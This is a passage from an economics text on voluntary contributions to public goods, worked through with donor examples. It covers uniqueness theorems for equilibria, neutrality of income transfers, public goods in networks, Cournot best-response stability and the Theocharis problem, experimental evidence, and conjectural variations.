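There cannot be two equilibria under this condition. At the first, no player gains by moving towards her contribution in the second, so her marginal payoff there times that change in contribution is zero or negative. At the second, no player gains by moving back, so her marginal payoff there times the same change is zero or positive. Each player's term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, so the sum cannot be negative, which contradicts the condition.

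In the donors' game, the marginal payoff is 12 − x − Q, where Q is the total in the fund. If gifts change by d₁, …, dₙ and the total changes by D, the sum is

−(d₁² + … + dₙ²) − D²,

which is negative for any number of donors. In the quadratic game, it is −d₁² − d₂² + 2c d₁d₂, which is always negative if c is between −1 and 1. When c = −2, raising one contribution by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives +2, and the condition fails.

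### The theorem of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian

Applying Rosen's condition requires checking the second derivatives of the payoffs. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian assume only that both the fund and private spending are normal goods, and they prove that their model of voluntary giving has exactly one equilibrium, and so only one possible total and one possible set of givers.

A donor's full income is her income plus the others' gifts. Let φᵢ(G) be the full income at which person i wants the fund to hold exactly G. In the two-donor game, φᵢ(G) = 2G. Person i wants to spend part of every extra dollar on herself, so φᵢ rises by more than a dollar for each dollar added to G. The corrected proof by Bergstrom and colleagues is as follows.

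1. In an equilibrium with total G, each giver's full income equals φᵢ(G). A non-giver's is at most φᵢ(G), because the fund is already at least as large as she would like.
2. Suppose there are s givers, and add up their full incomes. Each gift counts among the others' gifts for s − 1 givers, so the givers' own incomes add up to the sum of their φᵢ(G) minus (s − 1)G. Call this amount F(G). It rises with G, because each of the s terms rises faster than G and we subtract G only s − 1 times.
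3. Suppose there is a second equilibrium whose total, G′, is no larger than G. Look at the same s people, whether or not they give in the second equilibrium. By step 1, each one's full income there is at most φᵢ(G′). Their own gifts add up to at most G′, so the others' gifts, summed over these s people, come to at least (s − 1)G′. Their incomes therefore add up to at most F(G′).
4. Their incomes are the same in both equilibria, so F(G) ≤ F(G′). Since F rises with G, it follows that G ≤ G′, and the two totals must be equal. The total fixes every gift, because each person gives her income plus G minus φᵢ(G), or nothing if that is negative.

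Bergstrom and colleagues published the original proof in 1986. Richard Hirth of the University of Pennsylvania and Clive Fraser of Warwick independently wrote that the theorem was right but the proof was wrong, and each offered another proof. Bergstrom and colleagues preferred to call their proof "unduly opaque rather than wrong". Their 1992 note keeps its outline and explains one step that they admit was far from obvious. They do not name the step, but it is probably the third, which has to apply the list of givers from one equilibrium to another that might have different givers.

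The gifts are unique only if the fund is a normal good. It is not normal for the donor who values each dollar she keeps equally and wants the fund to reach 6, because she wants no more of it as she grows richer. With two such donors, every split of 6 is an equilibrium, so the total is unique but the gifts are not. If donors wanted a smaller fund as they grew richer, their reaction functions would have slopes steeper than −1, as in the quadratic game with c = −2. Even the totals differ in that game, with 4/3 in one equilibrium and 2 in the others.

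### One equation for any number of players

Cornes and Hartley reach the same theorem without comparing two equilibria. They use each player's replacement function, her contribution at each possible total.

To derive it, write the others' gifts as Q − x, where x is the donor's own gift. In the two-donor game, her reaction function becomes x = 6 − (Q − x)/2, and solving for x gives

r(Q) = 12 − Q, or 0 if that is negative.

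*Joint Production Games and Share Functions* explains the name. Suppose the fund holds 8 and someone removes 4. The donor's best response to the remaining 4 is to give 4, exactly the amount removed. If someone removes 5 instead, her best response to the remaining 3 is 4.5, less than the 5 removed. She would exactly replace only a removal of 4, so r(8) = 4. The function starts at Q = 6, the amount she would give alone, because below that she would have to replace more than the whole fund.

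In equilibrium, the replacement functions must add up to the total, Q. With two donors, 24 − 2Q = Q, so Q = 8. With n donors, n(12 − Q) = Q, so Q = 12n/(n + 1), compared with an efficient total of 6n.

One equation is enough because each player's best response depends only on the sum of the others' gifts. The total determines every gift, so it is the only unknown. Another player adds a term to the sum but no new unknown, even if her income and preferences differ from everyone else's.

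For example, suppose three donors each have an income of 12. The first has the usual payoff, kG, where k is the money she keeps. The second cares less about her own money, with payoff √k × G, and the third cares more, with payoff k² × G. They want to keep Q, Q/2 and 2Q respectively, so their replacement functions are 12 − Q, 12 − Q/2 and 12 − 2Q, or 0 where these are negative. The third donor gives nothing once Q reaches 6. The other two would together give 24 − 1.5Q, which equals Q when Q = 9.6, so the gifts are 2.4, 7.2 and 0. With reaction functions, we would have had to solve for three gifts at once and guess who gives nothing.

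The sum of the replacement functions falls as Q rises, so it can equal Q only once. If a reaction function has slope s, its replacement function has slope s/(1 + s), which is negative because normality puts s between −1 and 0.

The quadratic game with c = −2 shows how uniqueness can fail when s is below −1. For a total Q between 1 and 2, a player has two possible replacement amounts, 0 and 2Q − 2. If both players choose 2Q − 2, their contributions add up to Q when Q = 4/3, which gives the equal equilibrium. If one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 2Q − 2, their contributions add up to Q when Q = 2, which gives the two lopsided equilibria.

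Replacement functions can also rise, as when contributions are complements. In the quadratic game with c = 1/4, a player's replacement function is 1.6 + 0.2Q. Cornes and Hartley handle this case by dividing by Q to get her *share function*, 1.6/Q + 0.2, which falls as Q rises. In equilibrium the shares must add up to 1, which happens only at Q = 16/3, where each player contributes 8/3.

### Moving income between donors

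Neutrality, the result that small transfers between givers change nothing, follows directly from the replacement functions. With the payoff of the two-donor game, a donor with income m has the replacement function m − Q. If n people give and their incomes add up to M, then M − nQ = Q, so

Q = M/(n + 1).

The size of the fund does not depend on how income is divided among the givers, as long as they all still give. For example, with two givers and a combined income of 24, the fund holds 8.

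| Incomes | Gifts | Fund | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 64 and 64 |
| 15 and 9 | 7 and 1 | 8 | 64 and 64 |
| 16 and 8 | 8 and 0 | 8 | 64 and 64 |
| 20 and 4 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 100 and 40 |

With incomes of 15 and 9, each donor keeps 8, so the richer one is no better off than the poorer one. This holds up to incomes of 16 and 8, where the poorer donor gives nothing. If another 4 then moves from her to the richer donor, she has to cut her own spending because her gift cannot fall below zero. The richer donor splits her income of 20 equally between herself and the fund, which rises to 10.

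The same reasoning applies to taxes. If a government takes 2 from each of two donors with incomes of 12 and puts the money in the fund, each donor cuts her gift from 4 to 2 and the fund still holds 8. If it takes 5 from each, both stop giving, the fund holds 10, and each gets a payoff of 70 instead of 64.

Faias and colleagues describe a result that Itaya, de Meza and Myles proved in 1997. When donors have the same preferences, equal incomes do not maximise social welfare, because a transfer that goes just beyond the neutral range raises welfare. If incomes go from 16 and 8 to 17 and 7, the payoffs change from 64 each to 72.25 and 59.50, and their sum rises from 128 to 131.75. The worse-off donor loses 4.50, so this argument will not persuade anyone who cares only about that donor.

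Sometimes a transfer to the rich benefits everybody, as Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000. Suppose one person has an income of 20 and four others have 8 each. Only the rich person contributes, the fund holds 10, and each of the others has a payoff of 8 × 10 = 80. If each of the four transfers 1 to the rich person, the rich person has 24 and contributes 12. The payoff of each of the four rises to 7 × 12 = 84, and the rich person's rises from 100 to 144. The four have to act together, because a transfer of 1 from one person alone would raise the fund by only 0.5 and leave that person worse off.

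Extra income adds less to the fund as the number of givers grows. By the formula above, one more dollar of income for any giver adds 1/(n + 1) dollars to the fund, which is a third of a dollar with two givers and an eleventh with ten.

### Giving to neighbours

These results all assume that every gift reaches everyone. In a network, a gift reaches only the giver's neighbours, so players no longer respond to a common total, and one equation is no longer enough to find the equilibria.

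*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) started this line of research. In its model, each unit has a constant cost, and each player wants a certain total from her own contribution and her neighbours'. If that total is 6, a player gives 6 minus whatever her neighbours give, or nothing if they already give 6 or more.

Three such players in a line have two equilibria. In one, the middle player gives 6 and the others give nothing. In the other, the two end players give 6 each and the middle player gives nothing. The totals are 6 and 12, so even the total is no longer unique.

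Bramoullé and Kranton found that every network of two-way links has a *specialised* equilibrium, in which some players provide the full amount and the rest provide nothing. They also found that an extra link can do harm because, although it gives people access to more of the good, it weakens their reason to provide it. For example, if two people each have three friends of their own and there are no other links, those two can serve everyone by giving 6 each. If the two are then linked, they cannot both go on giving, because each already gets 6 from the other. In any specialised equilibrium, at least one of them stops and that person's three friends must each give 6, so the number of givers rises from two to at least four.

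Links can also run in one direction. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network of one-way links without loops has exactly one specialised equilibrium. Suppose three towns lie along a river, and cleaning up in one helps only the next town downstream. The first town gets no help and provides 6, so the second provides nothing and the third provides 6. The paper also proves that if the links become two-way, the old specialised equilibria survive and new ones may appear. In this example, the middle town provides 6 and the others provide nothing in the new equilibrium.

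A one-way ring of three has no specialised equilibrium, for the same reason that Ann, Beth and Carol had no pure equilibrium when they could only contribute or abstain. But if players can choose any amount, the only equilibrium is for each to give 3.

### The lowest eigenvalue

In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, each unit a neighbour contributes replaces one unit of a player's own contribution. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, allow it to replace only a fraction δ of a unit, so reaction functions have slope −δ. They show that whether the equilibrium is unique depends on δ and on one number describing the network.

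Suppose four donors sit at the corners of a square and benefit only from the gifts of the two donors next to them. Each has an income of 12 and the payoff of the two-donor game, so δ is 1/2 and her best gift is 6 − y/2, where y is the total her two neighbours give. If everyone gives 3, each is responding best. Each is also responding best if two opposite donors give 4 and the other two give 2, because 6 − 4/2 = 4 and 6 − 8/2 = 2. The same is true of 5 and 1, and of 6 and 0. There are infinitely many equilibria, all with a total of 12. If all four donors benefited from one another's gifts, the only equilibrium would be for each to give 2.4.

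The difference comes from how the change in a donor's gift relates to the total change in her neighbours' gifts. If gifts in the square change by +1, −1, +1 and −1 as we go round, the total change among each donor's neighbours is −2 times her own change. When all four donors are linked, the same pattern gives only −1 times her own change, because the donor opposite her is now also a neighbour and changes her gift by the same amount. When this multiple is the same for every donor, it is called an *eigenvalue* of the network. The lowest eigenvalue is −2 for the square and −1 for any group in which everyone is linked.

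Bramoullé and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if δ times the absolute value of the network's lowest eigenvalue is less than 1. For the square, this condition holds when δ is below 1/2. Our donors have a δ of exactly 1/2, so the result doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium for them. In a fully linked group of any size, the condition holds for any δ below 1, which is why adding donors to an ordinary fund never creates a second equilibrium.

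The proof uses a function P like the one we built for the two-donor game, which each player maximises, as far as her own gift goes, by playing her best response. For the square,

P = the sum of 12x − x² over the four donors, minus the product of the gifts for each linked pair.

Every equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of P. If P curves downwards in every direction, only one point can satisfy them. Suppose four donors each give 3, and their gifts then change by +t, −t, +t and −t. The squares lower P by 4t² and the products for the four linked pairs raise it by 4t², so P is flat in this direction and all these points are equilibria. If every donor is linked to every other, the products raise P by only 2t², and P curves downwards.

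If δ is above the limit, P curves upwards in some direction, and at least one equilibrium has a player who gives nothing. Suppose the four donors in the square care more about their own money, so that each has the payoff k² × G, where G is the total given by that donor and their neighbours. Each donor's best gift is then 4 − 2y/3, so δ is 2/3. In one equilibrium, all four give 12/7. In two others, one pair of opposite donors gives 4 each and the other pair gives nothing.

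The lowest eigenvalue is far below zero when players fall into two groups with links mostly between the groups. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which every player has three neighbours. In the first, two groups of three have every possible link between them and none inside them, and the lowest eigenvalue is −3. In the second, two triangles are joined by linking each corner of one to a different corner of the other, and the lowest eigenvalue is −2. If δ is 0.4, the first network has more than one equilibrium and the second has only one.

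When every player has the same number of neighbours, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Otherwise it may be stricter than needed. In a star, where one central player is linked to all the others and they are linked only to her, the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1, whatever the eigenvalue. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) point out in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* that a five-player star has the same eigenvalues as a square with a fifth, unconnected player. When δ is between 1/2 and 1, the square has three equilibria and the star has one, so eigenvalues alone do not determine the number of equilibria.

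### Beyond straight lines

Allouch's *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (2015) combines this work with the theorem of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. Reaction functions can be curved, as in their model, but gifts reach only neighbours. The equilibrium is unique if the share of an extra dollar that a donor would put towards the good is always less than 1 and more than 1 minus 1/|λ|, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue. When everyone is linked, λ is −1 and the lower limit is 0, so the condition is ordinary normality. In the square the lower limit is 1/2, so the condition requires donors to want to put more than half of any extra dollar into the good.

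Allouch also found that neutrality rarely survives outside networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Suppose three donors with the payoff of the two-donor game sit in a line and have incomes of 12, 15 and 12. They give 4.5, 3 and 4.5, a total of 12. Now suppose 1 unit of income moves from the first donor to the middle one. If the first gave 1 less and the middle one 1 more, neither would want to change further. But the middle donor is the third donor's only neighbour, so the third would receive an extra unit and cut her own gift, and the middle donor would then respond. The gifts settle at 3.25, 4.5 and 3.75, and the total falls to 11.5 although all three still give.

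Other papers relax the assumptions about payoffs. Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, assumes no specific payoff function and finds that uniqueness depends on the network's lowest eigenvalue, how sharply payoffs curve, and how strongly players affect one another. Rébillé and Richefort (2015), in *Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies*, let people give to several goods at once. They show that the equilibrium is unique if nobody can give to more than two goods and if, for each good, a unit from every other giver has less total effect on a person than a unit of their own. The second condition is severe because it fails whenever two people give to the same good and value each other's gifts as much as their own.

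Cheng and colleagues let the cost of each further unit rise, as it does when a Wikipedia article needs more and more specialised knowledge. Rising costs encourage people to share the work, but they do not always make the equilibrium unique. The counterexample is again a square, where each player can contribute up to 1. Either pair of opposite players can contribute 1 each while the other pair contributes nothing. Both arrangements are equilibria if a player with no help finds even her last bit of effort worth its cost, and a player with two contributing neighbours finds that even her first bit is not. Cheng and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if players affect one another only weakly compared with how quickly each player's own marginal payoff falls. They also prove uniqueness if the players are nearly alike and everybody's contribution counts almost equally for everyone, which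 brings the network close to the common fund.

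## Whether step-by-step adjustment reaches the equilibrium

Donors to a common fund have only one equilibrium, however many of them there are, but that does not explain how they would reach it. Suppose they give repeatedly, each time choosing the best response to what the others gave the previous time. Economists call this *best-response dynamics*, or the Cournot process, after Cournot, who used a version of it to argue that his two spring owners would end up where their reaction curves cross.

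### Cournot's argument

Cournot claimed that an owner who departs from the crossing point returns to it through "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". In the example with the demand curve p = 90 − D, the owners' successive quantities of 45, 22.5, 33.75 and 28.125 differ from the equilibrium of 30 by 15, 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875, so the error halves at each step.

The errors shrink only if the curves cross the right way round. Cournot drew a second figure with the curves swapped, in which the steps lead away from the crossing point, and argued that such a market cannot exist. He compared the points where the two curves meet the axis for owner 2's sales. Owner 1's curve meets it at 90 units in this example, because owner 1 stops selling only when owner 2 sells enough to drive the price to zero. Owner 2's curve meets it at 45, the quantity he sells when he has the market to himself.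 The quantity that drives the price to zero is always larger than the quantity a monopolist would choose, so owner 1's curve always meets this axis further out.

If the reaction curves are straight lines, the points where they meet the axes determine their slopes, and the proof is complete. Curved reaction functions can meet the axes in the right order and still cross too steeply in between. Contribution games also need not have anything like a price that falls to zero. In the quadratic game with c = −2, a player contributes 2 when alone but stops contributing once the other contributes 1, which is the order Cournot excluded. In the equal equilibrium, each player contributes 2/3. If one player contributes 0.7 and the two then take turns responding, the next contributions are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 1.2, 0 and 2. The players then stay at an unequal equilibrium, with one contributing 2 and the other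 0.

For two players, each full round of responses multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by the product of the two slopes, so the deviation shrinks to zero if that product is between −1 and 1. If both reaction functions rise, the players approach the equilibrium from one side. In the quadratic game with c = 1/4, two players who start at zero contribute 2, then 2.5, then 2.625, on the way to 8/3. When a game with rising reaction functions has several equilibria, which one the players reach depends on where they start. With the start-up charge of 3.125, they end at 8/3 if both start above 2 and at 0 if both start below 2.

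### A third donor

Two donors who start at zero and always respond at the same moment each give 6, then 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on. Each gift is half as far from 4 as the last and on the opposite side.

With three donors the equilibrium is 3 each. If they all start at zero, each gives 6. Each then sees 12 from the other two and gives nothing, so they alternate between 0 and 6 forever. Starting close to the equilibrium doesn't help, because gifts of 2.9 lead to gifts of 3.1, which lead back to 2.9.

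To find the general condition, suppose n donors have reaction functions with slope s, and all of them give e more than the equilibrium amount. Each donor sees the others giving (n − 1)e too much, so her next gift is off by s(n − 1)e. The errors shrink only if

|s| × (n − 1) < 1.

When all donors adjust at once with slopes of −1/2, each round multiplies the error in the total by −1/2 for two donors, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. The error therefore shrinks with two donors, keeps its size with three and grows with four. This is also true if the donors start with different errors, because the gaps between them halve in every round. Three donors who give 4, 3 and 2 already have the equilibrium total of 9, so they move to 3.5, 3 and 2.5 and converge to 3 each.

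Reghinos Theocharis published this result in 1960 for Cournot sellers with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, whose reaction functions also have a slope of −1/2. Two sellers reach the equilibrium, three oscillate forever, and four or more move steadily further from it. Tord Palander had given the general condition in Swedish in 1939. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, adds that Palander had presented much of the argument at a conference in 1936.

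The swings can't grow without limit, because nobody can sell or give less than zero. *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, by Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, shows that with five or more identical sellers, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which they all sell nothing in one period and each sell the monopoly quantity in the next. The only exceptions are starting points where the total equals the equilibrium total. Five donors with incomes of 12 would likewise end up alternating between giving 0 and 6 each, although their equilibrium gift is 2.

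When sellers have different costs, some may drop out and leave the rest to settle down. The same can happen among donors with different incomes. Suppose one donor has an income of 12, three others have 4 each, and all start by giving nothing. The richest donor gives 6, 3, 6, 5.25 and then 6 in every later round, while each of the others gives 2, 0, 0.5 and then nothing. The equilibrium, in which the richest donor gives 6 and the others give nothing, is stable because the three poorer donors' reaction functions are flat there.

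### Replies to Theocharis

Theocharis's result troubled economists because they expect a market with many sellers to approach perfect competition. Puu objects that each firm added to the model has a constant cost per unit and could therefore supply the whole market. When he gives firms capacity limits that tighten as their number grows, the instability disappears.

Börgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, enlarge the market by adding customers as well as sellers. When the market is large enough, the Cournot process normally converges if and only if the *cobweb process* does. In the cobweb process, each seller takes last period's price as given and supplies the quantity that would be best at that price. Near the equilibrium, this process converges when supply is less sensitive to price than demand is.

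Dividing a total income of 24 among three donors instead of two lowers each donor's income, but the slope of her reaction function is still −1/2. If three donors with incomes of 8 start at zero and adjust simultaneously, their contributions alternate between 4 and 0 and never reach the equilibrium.

A flatter reaction function helps adjustment converge. In 1961 Franklin Fisher showed that the market can be stable if the cost of each extra unit rises with output, because each seller then responds less to the others. Three donors with the payoff √k × G have the reaction function 8 − y/3. If they start at zero, they each give 8, 2.67, 6.22 and 3.85 in successive rounds, approaching 4.8. With four donors the left side of the condition is 1 again, so the flatter slope only raises the number of donors at which adjustment stops converging.

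Donors may also follow different rules. If one of three donors always gives 3, each of the other two responds with 4.5 − x/2, where x is the other's contribution, and they converge. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies this kind of mixture among firms, with some following Cournot's rule and others playing the equilibrium quantity, and includes Theocharis's limit of three as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions.

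### Taking turns and taking smaller steps

Theocharis assumes that all three sellers move at once and adjust fully to their best responses. If either assumption changes, the three donors reach their equilibrium. Suppose that Ann, Beth and Carol start at zero and take turns. Ann gives 6, Beth responds with 3 and Carol with 1.5. Ann then cuts her gift to 3.75, Beth raises hers to 3.375 and Carol raises hers to about 2.44. Their gifts are approaching the equilibrium of 3 each.

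The function P that gave the two-donor game its equilibrium explains why. For three donors who give x, y and z, it is

P = (12x − x²) + (12y − y²) + (12z − z²) − xy − xz − yz.

When one donor changes her gift and the others don't, P changes by exactly as much as her payoff. Game theorists call a function with this property a *potential*. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, notes that a Cournot market has a potential only if its demand curve is a straight line. Other Cournot markets may still have a weaker kind of potential, which each firm's best response maximises even though it doesn't track the firm's payoff exactly.

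A donor who moves to her best response raises P by at least the square of the change in her gift. Ann's first gift of 6 raises P from 0 to 36, Beth's gift of 3 raises it to 45, and Carol's 1.5 raises it to 47.25. P is highest, at 54, when all three give 3. So at most 54 changes can be one unit or more, and at most 5,400 can be a tenth of a unit or more. The changes must therefore shrink toward zero, and the gifts approach the game's only point where nobody wants to change.

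When all three donors jump from 0 to 6 together, each jump on its own would raise P by 36. But each of the three pairs of gifts lowers P by 6 × 6 = 36, so P ends where it started, at 0.

Smaller steps reduce this overlap. If all three donors move halfway to their best responses, each gives 3 and the fund reaches its equilibrium after one round. More generally, if n donors each move a fraction κ of the way, each round multiplies the error in the total by 1 − κ(n + 1)/2, so the error shrinks if κ is below 4/(n + 1). Three donors can move any fraction below 1, but nine have to move less than two fifths of the way. McManus and Quandt offered partial adjustment as a reply to Theocharis in 1961.

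*Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) compares these ways of adjusting when people contribute to a public good in a network. Updating one randomly chosen person at a time leads to the same stable outcomes as updating everyone in ever smaller steps. Simultaneous steps of a fixed size may lead elsewhere if they are too large. Bervoets and Faure also show that the stable outcomes are the local maxima of P, which helps to choose between equilibria. In the line of three people who each want a total of 6 from themselves and their neighbours, suppose the middle person is the only giver and slips from 6 to 5. The ends then give 1 each, the middle person cuts her gift to 4, and the ends raise theirs to 2. The middle person then cuts to 2 and finally to 0, and the ends finish at 6 each, which is the other equilibrium. After a similar slip from that equilibrium,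 the three return to it.

When each unit a neighbour gives replaces a full unit of one's own gift, a network often has a continuous range of equilibria. Bervoets and Faure found such a range in more than 99 per cent of the possible networks of ten people. No single point in the range is stable. If two linked people each give 3 and one raises her gift to 3.5, the other cuts hers to 2.5, and neither has a reason to go back. The range as a whole can still be stable, in the sense that people who leave it return to some point in it.

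Taking turns does not always lead players to an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who take turns go round the same loop of four pairs of choices as players who move together. The game has no potential, because a potential would have to rise at every step of the loop and still end at its original value. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* identifies a class of games in which influence between players has to be reciprocal, which rules out such loops. If these games have a finite number of choices, players who take turns always reach an equilibrium in a finite number of steps.

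### Deleting choices that are never best

Players might also reach an equilibrium by reasoning about one another before anyone gives anything. In the two-donor game, no gift above 6 is ever a best response. If neither donor will give more than 6, no gift below 3 is a best response. If neither will give less than 3, no gift above 4.5 is a best response, and the next step rules out gifts below 3.75. These limits are the same as the gifts in the Cournot process starting from zero, and they converge to 4.

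Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and Cournot stability*, shows that if deletion leaves each player with a single choice, the Cournot process converges from every starting point. Two donors can start with any gifts, but after one round neither gives more than 6, after two rounds neither gives less than 3, and so on. Börgers and Janssen prove the converse for their identical Cournot sellers. If deletion stops with a range of quantities left, the bottom of the range is the best response when everybody chooses the top, and vice versa. Sellers who all start at the bottom will then alternate between the two forever.

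With three donors, deletion removes gifts above 6 and then stops, because 0 is a best response to two gifts of 6, and 6 is a best response to two gifts of 0. Börgers and Janssen report that Douglas Bernheim found the same in 1984 for a linear market with many sellers, where every quantity from zero to the monopoly quantity survives. The three donors have a unique equilibrium, in which each gives 3, but they cannot find it merely by ruling out what the others would never do.

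Players can use this kind of reasoning without finding their best responses. Moulin showed that, in games where each payoff has a single peak, deleting choices that are never best has the same result as deleting choices that are always worse than some other choice. For example, a gift of 7 in the two-donor game gives a donor a lower payoff than a gift of 6 whatever the other donor gives, because her payoff keeps falling once her gift passes the peak.

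*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) shows that, under strategic substitutes, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single outcome exactly when only one list of contributions is unchanged after applying the combined best-response function twice. If two donors both give x, they both give 3 + x/4 after two rounds, which equals x only when x is 4. If three donors both times respond together, starting from x each, they move to 6 − x and then back to x for every x from 0 to 6, so the condition fails. Under strategic complements, Milgrom and Roberts showed that a unique equilibrium is enough for deletion to leave a single outcome.

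Börgers and Janssen show that when repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves one outcome, Cournot's rule converges to it, and so does a broad family of learning rules that Milgrom and Roberts called sophisticated learning. The outcome therefore depends little on exactly how donors learn when there are two of them, but it does depend on this when there are three.

### Are the players too short-sighted?

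*Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2014) describes the Cournot process as "individual myopic adaptation". Each player assumes that the others will repeat their last choice, even after they have repeatedly changed it. In the cycle of three donors, the total given by the other two alternates between 0 and 12, so each donor's prediction is wrong by 12 in every round, which anyone who kept records would notice.

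Noticing the cycle isn't enough to end it. Suppose all three donors notice that gifts repeat every second round, and each now expects the others to give what they gave two rounds ago. After gifts of 0 and 6, they give 6, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0 and so on. The cycle now takes four rounds, so the new forecast is wrong too. Puu (2006), in *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem*, concludes that sellers in a linear market of this kind cannot come to foresee one another's actions correctly.

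Defenders of the process reply that it describes learning from experience, not skilled forecasting. A learner can also use more than the last round. In *fictitious play*, a standard model of learning, each player responds to the average of the others' past choices. Three donors who start at zero give 6 each in the second round, as before. Each has now seen the others give a total of 0 and then 12, an average of 6, so each gives 3 in the third round and in every round after that.

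The objection is weaker when the process converges. In the two-donor game, a donor who expects the other to stand still is wrong by 6, then by 3, 1.5 and 0.75, so her assumption becomes nearly true. It stays badly wrong only in games where the process doesn't converge, and we should not expect people to keep following the rule in those games. Theocharis's cycle is therefore better evidence about the rule than about what four people would do.

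### In the laboratory

In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) report an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in which 48 participants played in groups of four for 40 rounds. Each participant represented a firm and chose a quantity from 0 to 100. The price was 100 minus the group's total, and each unit cost 1 to produce. The equilibrium was 19.8 each, or 79.2 in total, while the four would have earned the most together by producing 12.375 each.

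The reaction functions had a slope of −1/2, so under the Cournot process the total should end up alternating between 0 and 198. Huck and colleagues made this process easy to follow by giving participants an on-screen calculator that could show the most profitable reply to any total by the others. Participants used it in about two rounds out of three. In half of the groups, everybody could change their quantity every round. In the other half, each participant had a one in three chance of having to keep the old quantity, which in theory makes the process converge.

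| | Free to change every round | Sometimes stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the Cournot process | alternates between 0 and 198 | approaches 79.2 |
| Average total, last 20 rounds | 83.98 | 82.56 |
| Average standard deviation of the total, first half | 13.57 | 16.41 |
| Average standard deviation of the total, second half | 8.15 | 10.00 |

In the groups that were free to change every round, swings in the total shrank over time instead of growing as predicted. Totals settled slightly above the equilibrium in both halves of the experiment.

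When participants were free to change, they moved exactly to the best reply in only about 5 per cent of cases. In about half of the cases they moved towards it but covered less than four fifths of the distance, and in more than a fifth they moved away from it. Huck and colleagues found that a mixture of moving towards the best reply and copying the others' average quantity fitted the choices best. Copying the average leaves the group's total unchanged, as standing still would. The formula for partial steps therefore implies that four players converge if the weight on best replies is below 4/5, and the estimated weight was about 0.57 in the groups that could always change.

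Fictitious play would also have converged, but it fitted the individual choices badly, as nearly half of the participants' moves went in the opposite direction to its predictions. The experiment is good evidence against the literal Cournot process with four players, though it had only six groups in each condition and group members stayed the same in every round.

The slopes of the reaction functions do matter when there are two players. *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies* (Cox and Walker, 1998) tested duopolies with some equilibria that step-by-step adjustment should reach and others that it should leave. After a few rounds, participants played the stable equilibria in which both firms produce, but not the unstable equilibria or the stable ones in which one firm produces nothing. Their choices along the way did not fit the learning models that the paper tested. An unstable equilibrium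 is thus a poor prediction of play, but stability alone does not make an equilibrium a good prediction.

A group's total can also converge when its members' individual choices do not. Huck and colleagues compare their own markets with five-firm markets that Rassenti and colleagues ran in 2000. In the five-firm markets, total output converged but the individual firms' outputs did not, possibly because the firms had very different costs.

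In *What Do You Want To Know?*, Bigoni used software to record which information about the market and their rivals participants consulted before they chose. This information took effort to gather and process. She found that participants learned mainly by moving towards the best response. This agrees with the estimates from the four-firm markets, where best replies had more weight than imitation.

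## Reaction functions, beliefs about reactions, and the order of moves

In the experiments on the Cournot process, participants saw what the others had done and then chose again. But if Ann and Beth play the two-donor game once, choosing simultaneously, neither sees the other's gift in time to react. Ann's reaction function, 6 − y/2, gives her best gift for each gift y that Beth might make, and she uses only its value at the gift she expects from Beth. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, put "reaction" in quotation marks when describing such functions, because a one-period model leaves no opportunity to react.

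A slope of −1/2 means that Beth's best gift would be half a unit lower if she expected one more unit from Ann. The word "reaction" makes it easy to misread this as meaning that Beth will give half a unit less if Ann gives one unit more. Suppose each expects the other to give 4, but Ann puts 5 in her envelope. Beth's envelope still contains 4, so the fund gets 9, not 8.5, and Ann's payoff is 7 × 9 = 63.

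Economists have also studied donors who expect others to respond, donors who move first and donors who take turns. The gifts differ across these cases, even when the payoffs are the same.

### Believing that the other will respond

An equilibrium of a simultaneous game assumes that each donor takes the others' gifts as given. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, find this assumption hard to justify as a literal description of two people but easier to accept for a large group. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, finds it arbitrary for large groups too. If ten people with the same payoffs as in the two-donor game all give, and one gives a unit more, the fund grows by only a tenth of a unit after the other nine adjust. Sugden asks why a donor should ignore an offset that large.

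One alternative is to let each donor believe that the other's gift depends on her own. The economist Arthur Bowley introduced such beliefs, called *conjectural variations*, in 1924 for competing sellers. Suppose Ann believes that Beth will change her gift by r for each unit that Ann adds. Ann then expects an extra unit of her own to add 1 + r to the fund. Her payoff is (12 − x)(x + y), so her first-order condition becomes

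(12 − x)(1 + r) = x + y.

If r is 0, this is the ordinary condition and both donors give 4. If both believe that r is −1/2, each expects the other to offset half of any extra gift by giving less. With equal gifts the condition is (12 − x)/2 = 2x, so each gives 2.4. The fund holds 4.8 instead of 8, and each donor's payoff falls from 64 to about 46.

A donor who expects the other to match her gives more. If r is 1, each gives the efficient 6 and gets 72.

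### Requiring the belief to be true

Any gift between 0 and 6 is an equilibrium for some value of r, so the theory predicts little unless something restricts the beliefs. In 1981 Timothy Bresnahan proposed, for two competing sellers, that each seller's conjectured response should match the slope of the other's actual reaction function at the equilibrium. Economists call such conjectures *consistent*.

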